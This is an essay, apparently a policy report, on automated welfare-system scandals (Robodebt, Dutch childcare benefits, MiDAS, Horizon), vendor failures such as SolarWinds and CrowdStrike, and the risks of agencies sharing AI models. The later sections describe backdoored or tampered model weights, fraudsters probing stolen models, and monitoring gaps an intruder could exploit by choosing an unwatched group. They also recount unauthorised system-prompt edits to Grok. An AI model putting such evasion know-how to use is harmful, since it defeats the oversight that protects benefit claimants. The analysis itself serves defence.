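| Benefit she was due | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | No claim to check | $150 |

An income of $800 would cut her benefit by half of $700, or $350. The calculation produces a debt of $350 for each of 13 fortnights, or $4,550 in total, although she owes nothing. If she had really earned $800 a fortnight while claiming the full benefit, the calculation would have been right.

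Many claimants had years like hers. About 783,000 people were on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Another 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, found that almost nobody who worked while the scheme was running had completely stable earnings. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and told ANU Reporter for *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

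Before the Robodebt scheme, software found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest. They seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the income was steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In the scheme's first year, staff still handled cases manually but averaged far more often. In July 2016, the Department of Human Services moved the process online and removed most of the human work. By one estimate, it could then issue 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the cases staff had once investigated in a year.

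The department had legal powers to obtain fortnightly pay records, but it instead asked recipients for payslips and bank statements, sometimes from so long ago that they had no reason to have kept them. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reported that this shifted the burden of proof onto the recipients. In pilots covering 2,600 people, about 60% never responded. People who didn't respond could end up with a debt based on the average.

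### Five years of warnings

Officials had evidence that averaging was unlawful and inaccurate before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with it. That year, Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% of them differed. Some of those people may still have owed something, but this was a very poor result for a method that the department planned to use on hundreds of thousands of people.

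The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later concluded that a senior official had set out to mislead the cabinet.

Staff also objected to the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to establish a debt, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. By then the scheme was in the news almost daily. The department responded by restoring a manual step before any averaging, but a clerk's approval did not correct the error in an averaged debt. Over the next three financial years, the department used averaging in between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations.

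Outside scrutiny also failed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked about the scheme's legal basis. Social Services withheld the 2014 advice, and when it later handed the advice over, it falsely claimed that Human Services had changed its plans to address the lawyers' concerns. The ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited his report to defend the scheme.

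Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal, although an appeal would have brought the question into the open. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of Carney's ruling, and Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about it. The department complied in individual cases as far as was convenient and kept averaging everyone else's income. The scheme survived "numerous" rulings of this kind, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The royal commission concluded that individual appeals "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

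Two lawsuits in the Federal Court led to the scheme's end. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. The department tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in her case and in Deanna Amato's, which began in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave an opinion that left the department with no arguable defence. In November the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts based solely on averages.

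### What Robodebt cost

In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averages, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 440,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at more than 500,000. The royal commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme and believed there had been others.

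The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and dismantle, a net loss of A$565 million.

A 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. The victims' lawyers reopened the case because the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. That deal needed court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. It would bring the total to about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded.

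Few individuals have been penalised. The body that oversees public servants announced fines and demotions in 2024 but dismissed nobody. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer anyone for prosecution. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The royal commission had been harsher on Morrison, finding that he allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the legal advice.

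### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks the amounts after the year ends. Two separate things went wrong. A computer model helped choose which families to investigate, and a harsh rule determined how much they had to repay.

The tax authority began using the risk-scoring model in 2013. The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, then scored new ones, and staff checked those with the highest scores. For several years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials doing these checks were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority ruled the use of nationality unlawful and fined the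 tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

The recovery rule was much simpler. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the entire benefit for the year. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90% of it. She can prove she paid €800 of her €1,000 share, but has lost the receipt for the other €200. A proportionate rule would recognise €9,800 of costs and reclaim 90% of the missing €200, which is €180, but under the all-or-nothing rule she would have to repay €9,000. If the same thing happened five years in a row, she would owe €45,000.

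An unbiased model would have exposed different families to the same ruinous demands. If the rule had been proportionate, the biased model would still have discriminated, but most families would have faced much smaller bills. Some of the worst cases did not depend on the model. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because investigators suspected the families' childminding agency.

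Unlike in Robodebt, officials looked at the files, but nobody who handled a family's case believed they had the power to soften the result. The law had no general hardship clause, and the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, held for years that the authority had to reclaim everything. Parents had to document each payment, sometimes without knowing which document the authority considered missing.

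In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote that it had wronged the 300 families and should compensate them, but her superiors set her memo aside. In August the national ombudsman also criticised the authority's treatment of the families and called for compensation. The all-or-nothing rule lasted until October 2019, when the Council of State reversed its position and found that the law had always allowed smaller demands.

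A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, compared with early estimates of about 26,000. The expected cost of putting things right had risen to many billions of euros. Prosecutors decided not to bring a criminal case. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government.

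### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Two years before Robodebt, Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar mistake. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with their employers'. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and in some cases the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who worked the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the other seven could therefore appear to have hidden earnings.

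An overpayment is fraud only if the claimant meant to deceive, and staff used to decide whether he had. MiDAS replaced their judgment with a short questionnaire, sent to the claimant's online account with the agency, which he might not have opened since finding a new job. If he didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The agency's staff had shrunk by about 400 around the time of the launch.

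State law set the penalty at four times the overpayment, on top of repaying the overpayment with interest. Someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much owed at least $5,000, which the agency could take from their wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took the money, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed.

The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone. The state reversed 20,965 of them. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015.

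| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share the state reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | About 70% |

These are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims, most of which never led to an accusation. Some of the people the state cleared of fraud had still been overpaid by mistake. The state reversed more than four in ten findings even when staff had taken part, and findings made by software alone were wrong about twice as often, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

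The agency stopped making fully automatic findings of fraud in August 2015, less than two years after the launch. Claimants had begun to sue, and journalists and lawyers were asking why so many fraud cases were overturned on appeal. By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million and moved the agency's director to another post. Claimants who wanted damages for lost homes and ruined credit waited until 2022 for Michigan's Supreme Court to rule that they could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024.

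### Horizon and the missing money

The British Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, self-employed shopkeepers who are responsible for the branch's cash. From 1999 it gave them an accounting system called Horizon, made by the technology company Fujitsu. If Horizon showed £20,000 in the till and the subpostmaster could find only £15,000, the Post Office demanded the missing £5,000 and often accused her of stealing it.

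Some of the missing money had never existed. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 to another branch, and a bug caused Horizon to record the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Horizon had many such bugs, which affected different branches at different times. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, although the Post Office denied this for years.

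The Post Office investigated and prosecuted subpostmasters itself, in cases where it was also the supposed victim. In most English criminal cases, the police investigate and a separate body decides whether to prosecute. The Post Office read subpostmasters' contracts as making them liable for almost any shortfall. Courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Few subpostmasters could produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Many recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems.

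*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported on bugs in Horizon. That year a Post Office lawyer also advised that a Fujitsu expert had failed to disclose such bugs when giving evidence against subpostmasters. The Post Office largely stopped bringing these prosecutions by 2015, but it kept defending Horizon in court until 2019. That December a judge in a case brought by 555 claimants ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

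Sir Wyn Williams, who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction" that the system's data was always accurate. He counted about 1,000 people convicted based on Horizon data and about 10,000 eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

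The volume covers the human cost and the compensation, which Williams criticised as slow and too often adversarial. It leaves the question of blame to a later volume. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,000 people. Police were investigating possible crimes by people involved in the prosecutions, but warned that any trials were years away.

### Laws, targets and officials' choices

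In all four scandals, software made it easy to produce or select cases, but people decided what would follow. Averaging could have been a harmless way to choose whom to ask about their income, but it became dangerous when Human Services used it to establish debts. The Post Office treated Horizon shortfalls as evidence of theft, when they could have prompted a check of the system's logs.

Politicians and managers often wanted large numbers of cases. Robodebt was expected to save billions when Australian ministers were demanding cuts to the welfare budget. The Attorney-General's Department describes intense pressure on public servants to deliver savings, and a culture that discouraged reporting bad news. Dutch politicians called for a crackdown on benefit fraud after the press exposed a criminal gang in 2013, and the government expected its anti-fraud work to pay for itself. In Michigan, penalties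 brought the unemployment agency tens of millions of dollars.

Human officials could have done much of this harm without computers. Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule because they read the law too strictly, and the country's most senior judges agreed with them. In Robodebt's first year, staff averaged incomes manually. Automation meant that staff time no longer limited how many people were affected. An official who mishandled ten cases a week would take 38 years to reach 20,000, a number Robodebt's software could reportedly reach in a week.

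### Are uniform errors easier to correct?

Supporters of automation can draw the opposite lesson, that one uniform error is easier to correct than many different ones. When software applies one wrong rule to everyone, a claimant can prove the error once, a court can rule on it for all the others, and a programmer can fix it with one change. The agency's database should also identify the people it owes money. When officials misjudge cases in different ways, lawyers have no common error to challenge. No single court ruling could remove the disparities between asylum judges, for example.

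Eight weeks after receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion, the Australian government stopped averaging incomes, and it could identify the affected debts and cancel them together. Michigan reviewed every fraud finding from a 22-month period. In May 2024, Britain's parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions at once, after appeal courts had spent years overturning such convictions one by one. If hundreds of thousands of Australians had suffered unrelated mistakes by different officials, most would probably never have received a refund.

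But the corrections came late.

| | When officials used the faulty method | What ended it | When victims received redress as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 to November 2019 | Government legal advice and a lawsuit | Refunds from 2020; further compensation agreed in 2025 |
| Dutch recovery rule | For more than a decade, until October 2019 | A court's reversal of its own position | Payments from 2021, still continuing in 2025 |
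| MiDAS automatic fraud findings | October 2013 to August 2015 | Lawsuits and publicity | Refunds by 2017; damages approved in 2024 |
| Horizon prosecutions | About 2000 to 2015 | Mounting doubts about the evidence | Group settlement in 2019; convictions quashed in 2024 |

Even MiDAS, the quickest to end, led to tens of thousands of false accusations. Robodebt continued for two years and eight months after Carney explained in a ruling what was wrong with it. The delay had little to do with finding or repairing the error. Simple arithmetic could have proved that averaging gave wrong answers for people with uneven incomes.

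The uniformity of the error may itself have encouraged officials to resist admitting it. An agency that admits one caseworker's mistake loses one case, but when Human Services faced Masterton's claim, an admission about her debt would have undermined hundreds of thousands of others, as well as savings the government had already promised. Recalculating her debt and hoping the legal question went away cost far less. An agency can go on doing this for years if it settles with the few people who sue and nobody else hears about it.

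To make this harder, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions and that agencies release the rules behind automated decisions so independent experts can examine them. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, says the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

Horizon exposes a different weakness in the argument, because its errors were not uniform. A subpostmaster in Wales could not rely on proof of a bug in Dalmellington if a different bug had affected her branch. In all of these cases the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, and the claimants needed a long, expensive trial to disprove this. Language models may be more like Horizon than Robodebt. A lawyer could show that Robodebt's averaging was wrong with one example and a reading of the law. To show that a model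 underrates back pain, she would need to compare its decisions on many files, and the vendor might have replaced that version before the case reached court. The royal commission also warned that more complex AI would make it harder to understand where and how a failure arose.

Fixing the rule does not undo the damage. The Dutch court could abolish all-or-nothing recovery in one ruling, but officials have had to assess the losses family by family because each family lost something different, such as a house or a marriage. The same is true of people in Michigan who went bankrupt over a debt that the state later cancelled.

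These four cases are a biased sample because they became famous for how long officials took to correct them. An agency that reverses the effects of a faulty rule within days does not face a public inquiry. Nobody has a reliable count of such quick corrections, so these cases don't show how long a typical correction takes. A faster system does leave an agency less time to correct an error before it harms many people. A department that wrongly accuses 100 people a week for three years harms about 15,600 people. Software that wrongly accuses 2,000 a week harms that many in less than eight weeks.

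## When a shared vendor fails or is breached

An agency may not know about a vendor's fault and may have no way to fix it, whereas Australian officials chose to average people's incomes and could have stopped at any time. The best evidence on vendor failures comes from ordinary software. Between 2020 and 2024, failures at three companies each affected several US federal agencies, the first through an altered update, another through a faulty update and another through a stolen key.

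### SolarWinds and the altered update

Many US federal agencies used Orion, a SolarWinds program for monitoring and managing computer networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service exploited this widespread use.

The intruders entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019 and began by adding test code to Orion. In February 2020 they put malicious code into a file that SolarWinds then unknowingly included in its regular updates. Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June. Once installed, the code did nothing for about two weeks, to avoid detection. It then collected information about the customer's systems and, in some cases, contacted the intruders' servers. The intruders used what they received to decide whether to go further.

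SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, but that the intruders exploited fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The intruders wanted intelligence, which most customers didn't have, and leaving those customers alone probably helped the intruders stay hidden.

The intruders had more power than the number of victims suggests. GAO noted that they could have used the same access for far more destructive operations. An intruder who wanted to disrupt the government rather than spy on it would have had less reason to be selective about targets.

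An outside cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020, and the public learned of the attack in December. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of federal civilian networks, then ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected devices. Some agencies had kept too little data for investigators to establish what had happened. More than a year later, GAO warned that the intruders might still have hidden access.

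GAO had already identified seven practices for managing risks from suppliers. Few of the 23 agencies it examined had adopted them, according to GAO's *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates*.

### CrowdStrike and the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which monitors computers for attacks. CISA chose the company in 2021 to help protect federal civilian networks, according to FedScoop's *Federal government agencies affected by worldwide IT outage*. On July 19, 2024, a Falcon update crashed computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and government offices around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*).

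A small mistake caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained new patterns for Falcon to look for. The template for these patterns had 21 fields, but another part of Falcon supplied only 20 items of data to compare with them. This mismatch had existed since February without doing any harm, because tests and earlier updates had always set the last field to "accept anything", so Falcon never tried to read the missing item. The July update was the first to require a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first item, read memory outside the list and crashed. The whole computer crashed too, because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows.

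CrowdStrike had a program that checked updates before release. But both the program and the template it was checking were written on the false assumption that Falcon would receive all 21 items, so the program approved the update.

The company also sent the update to everyone at once. It released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But neither safeguard covered this update, which was "configuration data" rather than code. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

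Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. IBM's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* explains that a computer that could not start properly could not download the correction. Some computers recovered after several restarts. For others, staff following Microsoft's instructions had to insert a USB key, restart the computer in a special mode and run a repair program. Encrypted computers sometimes also required a recovery key.

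Accounts differ on how many computers needed this treatment. Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) says that most customers could simply restart and receive the safe version, but CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* says that the workaround required repairing every affected device manually. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company introduced automated repairs on July 22, and about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by July 29.

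Federal News Network's *Crowdstrike outage* reported that the Social Security Administration closed its field offices that Friday and planned to reopen them on Monday. The warehouse worker with the injured back could not have applied in person, although the agency's phone lines and many of its online services still worked. In a letter to GSA, senators also mentioned delays at Customs and Border Protection and disruption at the Indian Health Service (U.S. Senate, 2024).

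The Transportation Security Administration and the Postal Service said that the outage had not directly affected them, and Veterans Affairs knew of no effect on its health care. CrowdStrike had nearly a fifth of the market for this kind of software, so many organisations used other products. Even so, the outage closed every Social Security field office for a day, and Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, said that it illustrated the "risks of consolidation".

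### One signing key for everyone's email

When an official signs in to her email, an identity system gives her computer a token that the mail server accepts as proof of who she is. The identity system signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began using such a key to read email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key work on organisations' accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that the key and the flaw together could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

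The hackers used this power against 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Like the SolarWinds intruders, they were spies who used only a small part of their access.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic system to warn staff about aging keys. Microsoft was trying to avoid a failure that would affect all its customers, but stopping the replacements left it open to another failure of that kind.

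Security staff at the State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the breach in June, using an alert they had built from a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but they investigated and called Microsoft. A week later, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was also a victim. If State had bought a cheaper licence or ignored the alert, the hackers might have gone on reading both departments' email for much longer.

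By the end of June, Microsoft had cancelled the key, and the hackers almost immediately went back to phishing (tricking people into handing over their login details). Cancelling the key protected every customer at once, a kind of central fix that CrowdStrike's customers didn't have.

The Cyber Safety Review Board judged the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the hackers got the key and still didn't know in March 2024. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023. In November it told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until the following March. For those six months, customers had to rely on the vendor's mistaken account to judge whether it could happen again.

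### Two more attacks through Microsoft

Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email in November 2023, and the company discovered them on January 12, 2024. They also reached some of its source code and internal systems, according to TechTarget. Some of the stolen emails were between Microsoft and federal agencies, and some contained login details that customers had sent the company. CISA warned that the hackers were using these details to try to enter customers' systems. Its emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, called the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered agencies to review the stolen emails and reset any exposed logins. A breach of a vendor's emails with its customers can therefore endanger them even if nobody tampers with its product.

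In July 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reported that the flaw was a variant of one Microsoft had patched earlier that month and affected only servers organisations ran themselves. Press counts of the federal agencies affected ranged from four to more than a dozen, according to SecurityWeek. One of these agencies was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which limits its staff to a few trusted AI models. A spokesperson for its parent department told CyberScoop that the damage was minimal because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaw.

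### The 2003 dispute about monoculture

Security specialists had been arguing about this kind of dependence for two decades. In September 2003, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's near-monopoly of desktop operating systems endangered the economy and national security. Identical systems have identical weaknesses, so an attack that works on one computer will work on most of the others. They concluded, "The goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in Windley, 2003, *The Cost of Principle*). According to CRN's *Experts*, they urged the federal government to diversify its software and demand that Microsoft's products work well with other companies' products.

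The security company @stake fired its employee Dan Geer. According to EDRi, it said that he had published the report without approval and that the report contradicted the company's views. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory".

Three years later, Microsoft announced that it would scramble the code in its next version of Windows so that copies differed and an attack was less likely to work on all of them. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that this gave Geer a sense of "total vindication". Scrambling of this sort would not have protected anyone from Robodebt, because it does not change what the software does, and every scrambled copy would still have averaged incomes.

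A good argument for a single supplier is that one well-defended vendor may be safer than several weak ones. Suppose ten agencies each run their own email, and each has a 10% chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one agency is breached that year is 65%. If all ten move to a vendor with a 2% annual chance of a breach, they are much safer on average.

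| | Ten separate systems | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies breached each year | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one agency is breached | 65% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are breached in one year | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 |

A government that mainly worries about leaks should choose the shared vendor. If it worries more about losing control of all its agencies at once, it has a reason to keep their systems separate and may accept more small breaches as a result.

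The SharePoint attacks support the defenders. Agencies that ran their own servers had to protect and repair each one, while Microsoft's cloud customers had nothing to fix. Those agencies were not really independent of each other, because their servers all used the same flawed software, so they had the shared weakness of a monoculture without the vendor's central defences.

The Exchange Online breach weakens the reply, because the hackers attacked the cloud service itself. The board also found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so a vendor's size does not guarantee good defences. The 2% in the example would probably rise as more agencies joined, since a vendor with more customers is a more valuable target.

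### The same channels at an AI vendor

An agency depends on its AI model vendor in most of the ways it depends on its email or security software vendor.

| What agencies share | Closest case in ordinary software | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SolarWinds' altered file | Every copy behaves as the intruder intended |
| Hosting, the computers that run the model | Exchange Online | Drafting stops everywhere, or an intruder reads case files |
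| Access platform | The stolen signing key | An intruder acts as an official or administrator at many agencies |
| Updates | CrowdStrike's faulty update | Every agency receives the same fault within a short time |

A model's weights are the component most like the altered file in SolarWinds' Orion software, because every customer uses the same ones. Experiments have shown that tampering with training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. An agency that downloads a model can check that its copy matches the vendor's release, but that kind of check would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because SolarWinds itself released the altered updates. An agency that uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, so it cannot check them.

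Many organisations download models from a host such as Hugging Face. If an intruder replaced a popular model there with an altered copy, anyone who downloaded it without checking it against the vendor's original would end up with the altered version. That could include contractors who build tools for agencies, and the agencies might not know where their contractors got the model.

Stealing the weights would not by itself change any agency's decisions, but a fraudster could run the stolen model privately and try thousands of versions of a false disability claim until one got a favourable draft.

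Agencies that use different models can still share a weakness, because one cloud company may host models from several vendors. The day before the CrowdStrike outage, an unrelated fault at Microsoft's Azure cloud cut off customers in the central United States for about half a day, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a similar fault hit a cloud that hosts two agencies' models, both agencies would have to wait or draft by hand. A breach of the host could be worse than an outage, since the files officials give a model contain medical records and bank details.

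A platform such as USAi is convenient because one login gives access to many models, but an intruder with a forged login could read what officials had typed into any of them. With administrator access, the intruder might also be able to change settings for many users at once.

Faulty updates are the kind of vendor failure that already has an AI example. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, and like CrowdStrike, it had no test for the fault it released. CrowdStrike also tested and staged its code more carefully than its configuration, and the configuration caused the outage. An AI vendor could have a similar gap. It might spend months testing new weights but change a system prompt in an afternoon, although the prompt can alter as many answers.

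In one respect, AI customers are better off than CrowdStrike's were. If a vendor's hosted model breaks, the agencies' own computers still work, and the vendor can restore the previous version in one place, without anyone having to visit thousands of offices to repair machines by hand.

### Faults that do not stop the work

CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong because their screens turned blue. The SolarWinds and Exchange Online intruders stayed hidden longer, but both left the kinds of traces security staff know how to look for. The code in Orion contacted outside servers, and the stolen key left unusual entries in a mail log. A model that has begun to judge claims a little differently might not fail visibly or leave such traces. The only evidence may be its decisions, each of which may look reasonable.

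Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions a week and normally approves 40% of claims. Luck alone will typically move the weekly approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so one week's figures are too noisy to show that a bad update has lowered the rate to 39%. The drop becomes twice as large as the typical effect of luck only after about 9,600 decisions, or nearly ten weeks. By then the model has wrongly refused about 96 people.

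A fault that affects only a small group is harder to see in the overall approval rate. If the model starts refusing everyone in a group that makes up 1% of claimants, and the group's usual approval rate was also 40%, the overall rate falls by only 0.4 points. Detecting that drop by the same standard would take about 60,000 decisions, which is more than a year's worth. It could take longer in practice, because approval rates also change with the economy and the law.

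An auditor who already suspected the right group would find the fault quickly. The group sends in about ten claims a week, and normally four of them succeed. Chance alone would produce a week with no approvals less than 1% of the time, and two such weeks in a row hardly ever. The State Department's alert also worked because its security staff had decided in advance which log to watch and what would look strange in it. Benefits offices would need to decide which kinds of claimant to watch, and an intruder who knew their choice could pick a different group.

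The vendor can usually undo its own mistake faster than agencies can undo its effects. A vendor that found a fault in its model could restore the old version for everyone, much as Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, but the refusals already sent would stand until each agency reopened them. To reopen the right ones, an agency has to know which version of the model drafted each decision. If it kept no record, it would have to review every claim the model had handled since it was last known to be working properly.

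## Changing every agency's decisions through one instruction

Some people are entitled to change a shared model as part of their job, so they don't have to break into it as an intruder would. Governments often change how officials decide cases, and most of these changes are lawful. With a shared model, fewer people have to cooperate to make such a change, and they may leave fewer written records.

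### Two routes from a policy to a million decisions

Suppose the head of a disability programme wants to give less weight to pain that no scan explains. The programme has 1,000 examiners, who decide a million claims a year. In one version of the office, the examiners write the decisions themselves, and in the other, a model drafts every decision under a system prompt they all share. The staff numbers in this table are illustrative.

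| Step | Examiners write the decisions | A model drafts the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the change is lawful | 5 lawyers, who leave written advice | Nobody, unless the editor asks |
| Put it into words | 10 policy staff, who leave drafts and a new manual | 1 editor, who leaves the new wording |
| Pass it on | 100 managers, who leave emails and training material | Software, which may log the edit |
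| Apply it to claims | 1,000 examiners, who leave their reasons on file | The model, which leaves drafts for examiners to sign |
| Check the results | 20 reviewers, who leave error reports | The same 20 reviewers, who may not know about the edit |

The first route needs 1,135 people, and any of them can ask questions, stall or refuse. If one examiner in ten quietly ignores the new guidance, about 100,000 claims a year are still decided under the old standard. The second route needs one editor, plus a second person if the agency requires approval for edits. The examiners can refuse to sign the drafts, but only if they notice the drafts have changed.

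Secrets are also easier to keep in a small group. If each person who knows about an improper instruction has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 examiners stay silent is about 1 in 23,000. For a group of three, it is 97%. Real officials don't decide independently, since fear of dismissal can silence a whole office. Reporting also may not achieve much, as the staff who objected to Robodebt found.

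On both routes, a US agency that changes a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, even if it makes the change in a prompt. Lawyers would probably raise this requirement on the first route before the change reached any claimant, but on the second, the prompt takes effect even if nobody has thought about the law.

Written legal advice can matter years later. Australian officials withheld their lawyers' 2014 advice on Robodebt from the ombudsman, but the royal commission eventually read it. If someone edits an AI model's instruction without consulting a lawyer, there is no such advice for an inquiry to find.

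Changing a reference document is closer to the old way of working. If someone rewrites the manual's paragraph on pain, examiners can read the new version and question it, although they have less reason to open the manual when a model looks things up for them. Fine-tuning is harder to inspect. A few engineers could probably make the model stricter by training it on the strictest examiners' past decisions. The training examples and logs might survive, but they would not contain a written statement of the policy.

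### Three changes to Grok

The best-known examples of small edits with large effects come from xAI's Grok, which answers questions in its own app and in public replies on Elon Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone. The company removed the instruction. Babuschkin also pointed out that users had caught the change because xAI deliberately let them see the prompt.

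On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing its review process. It did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

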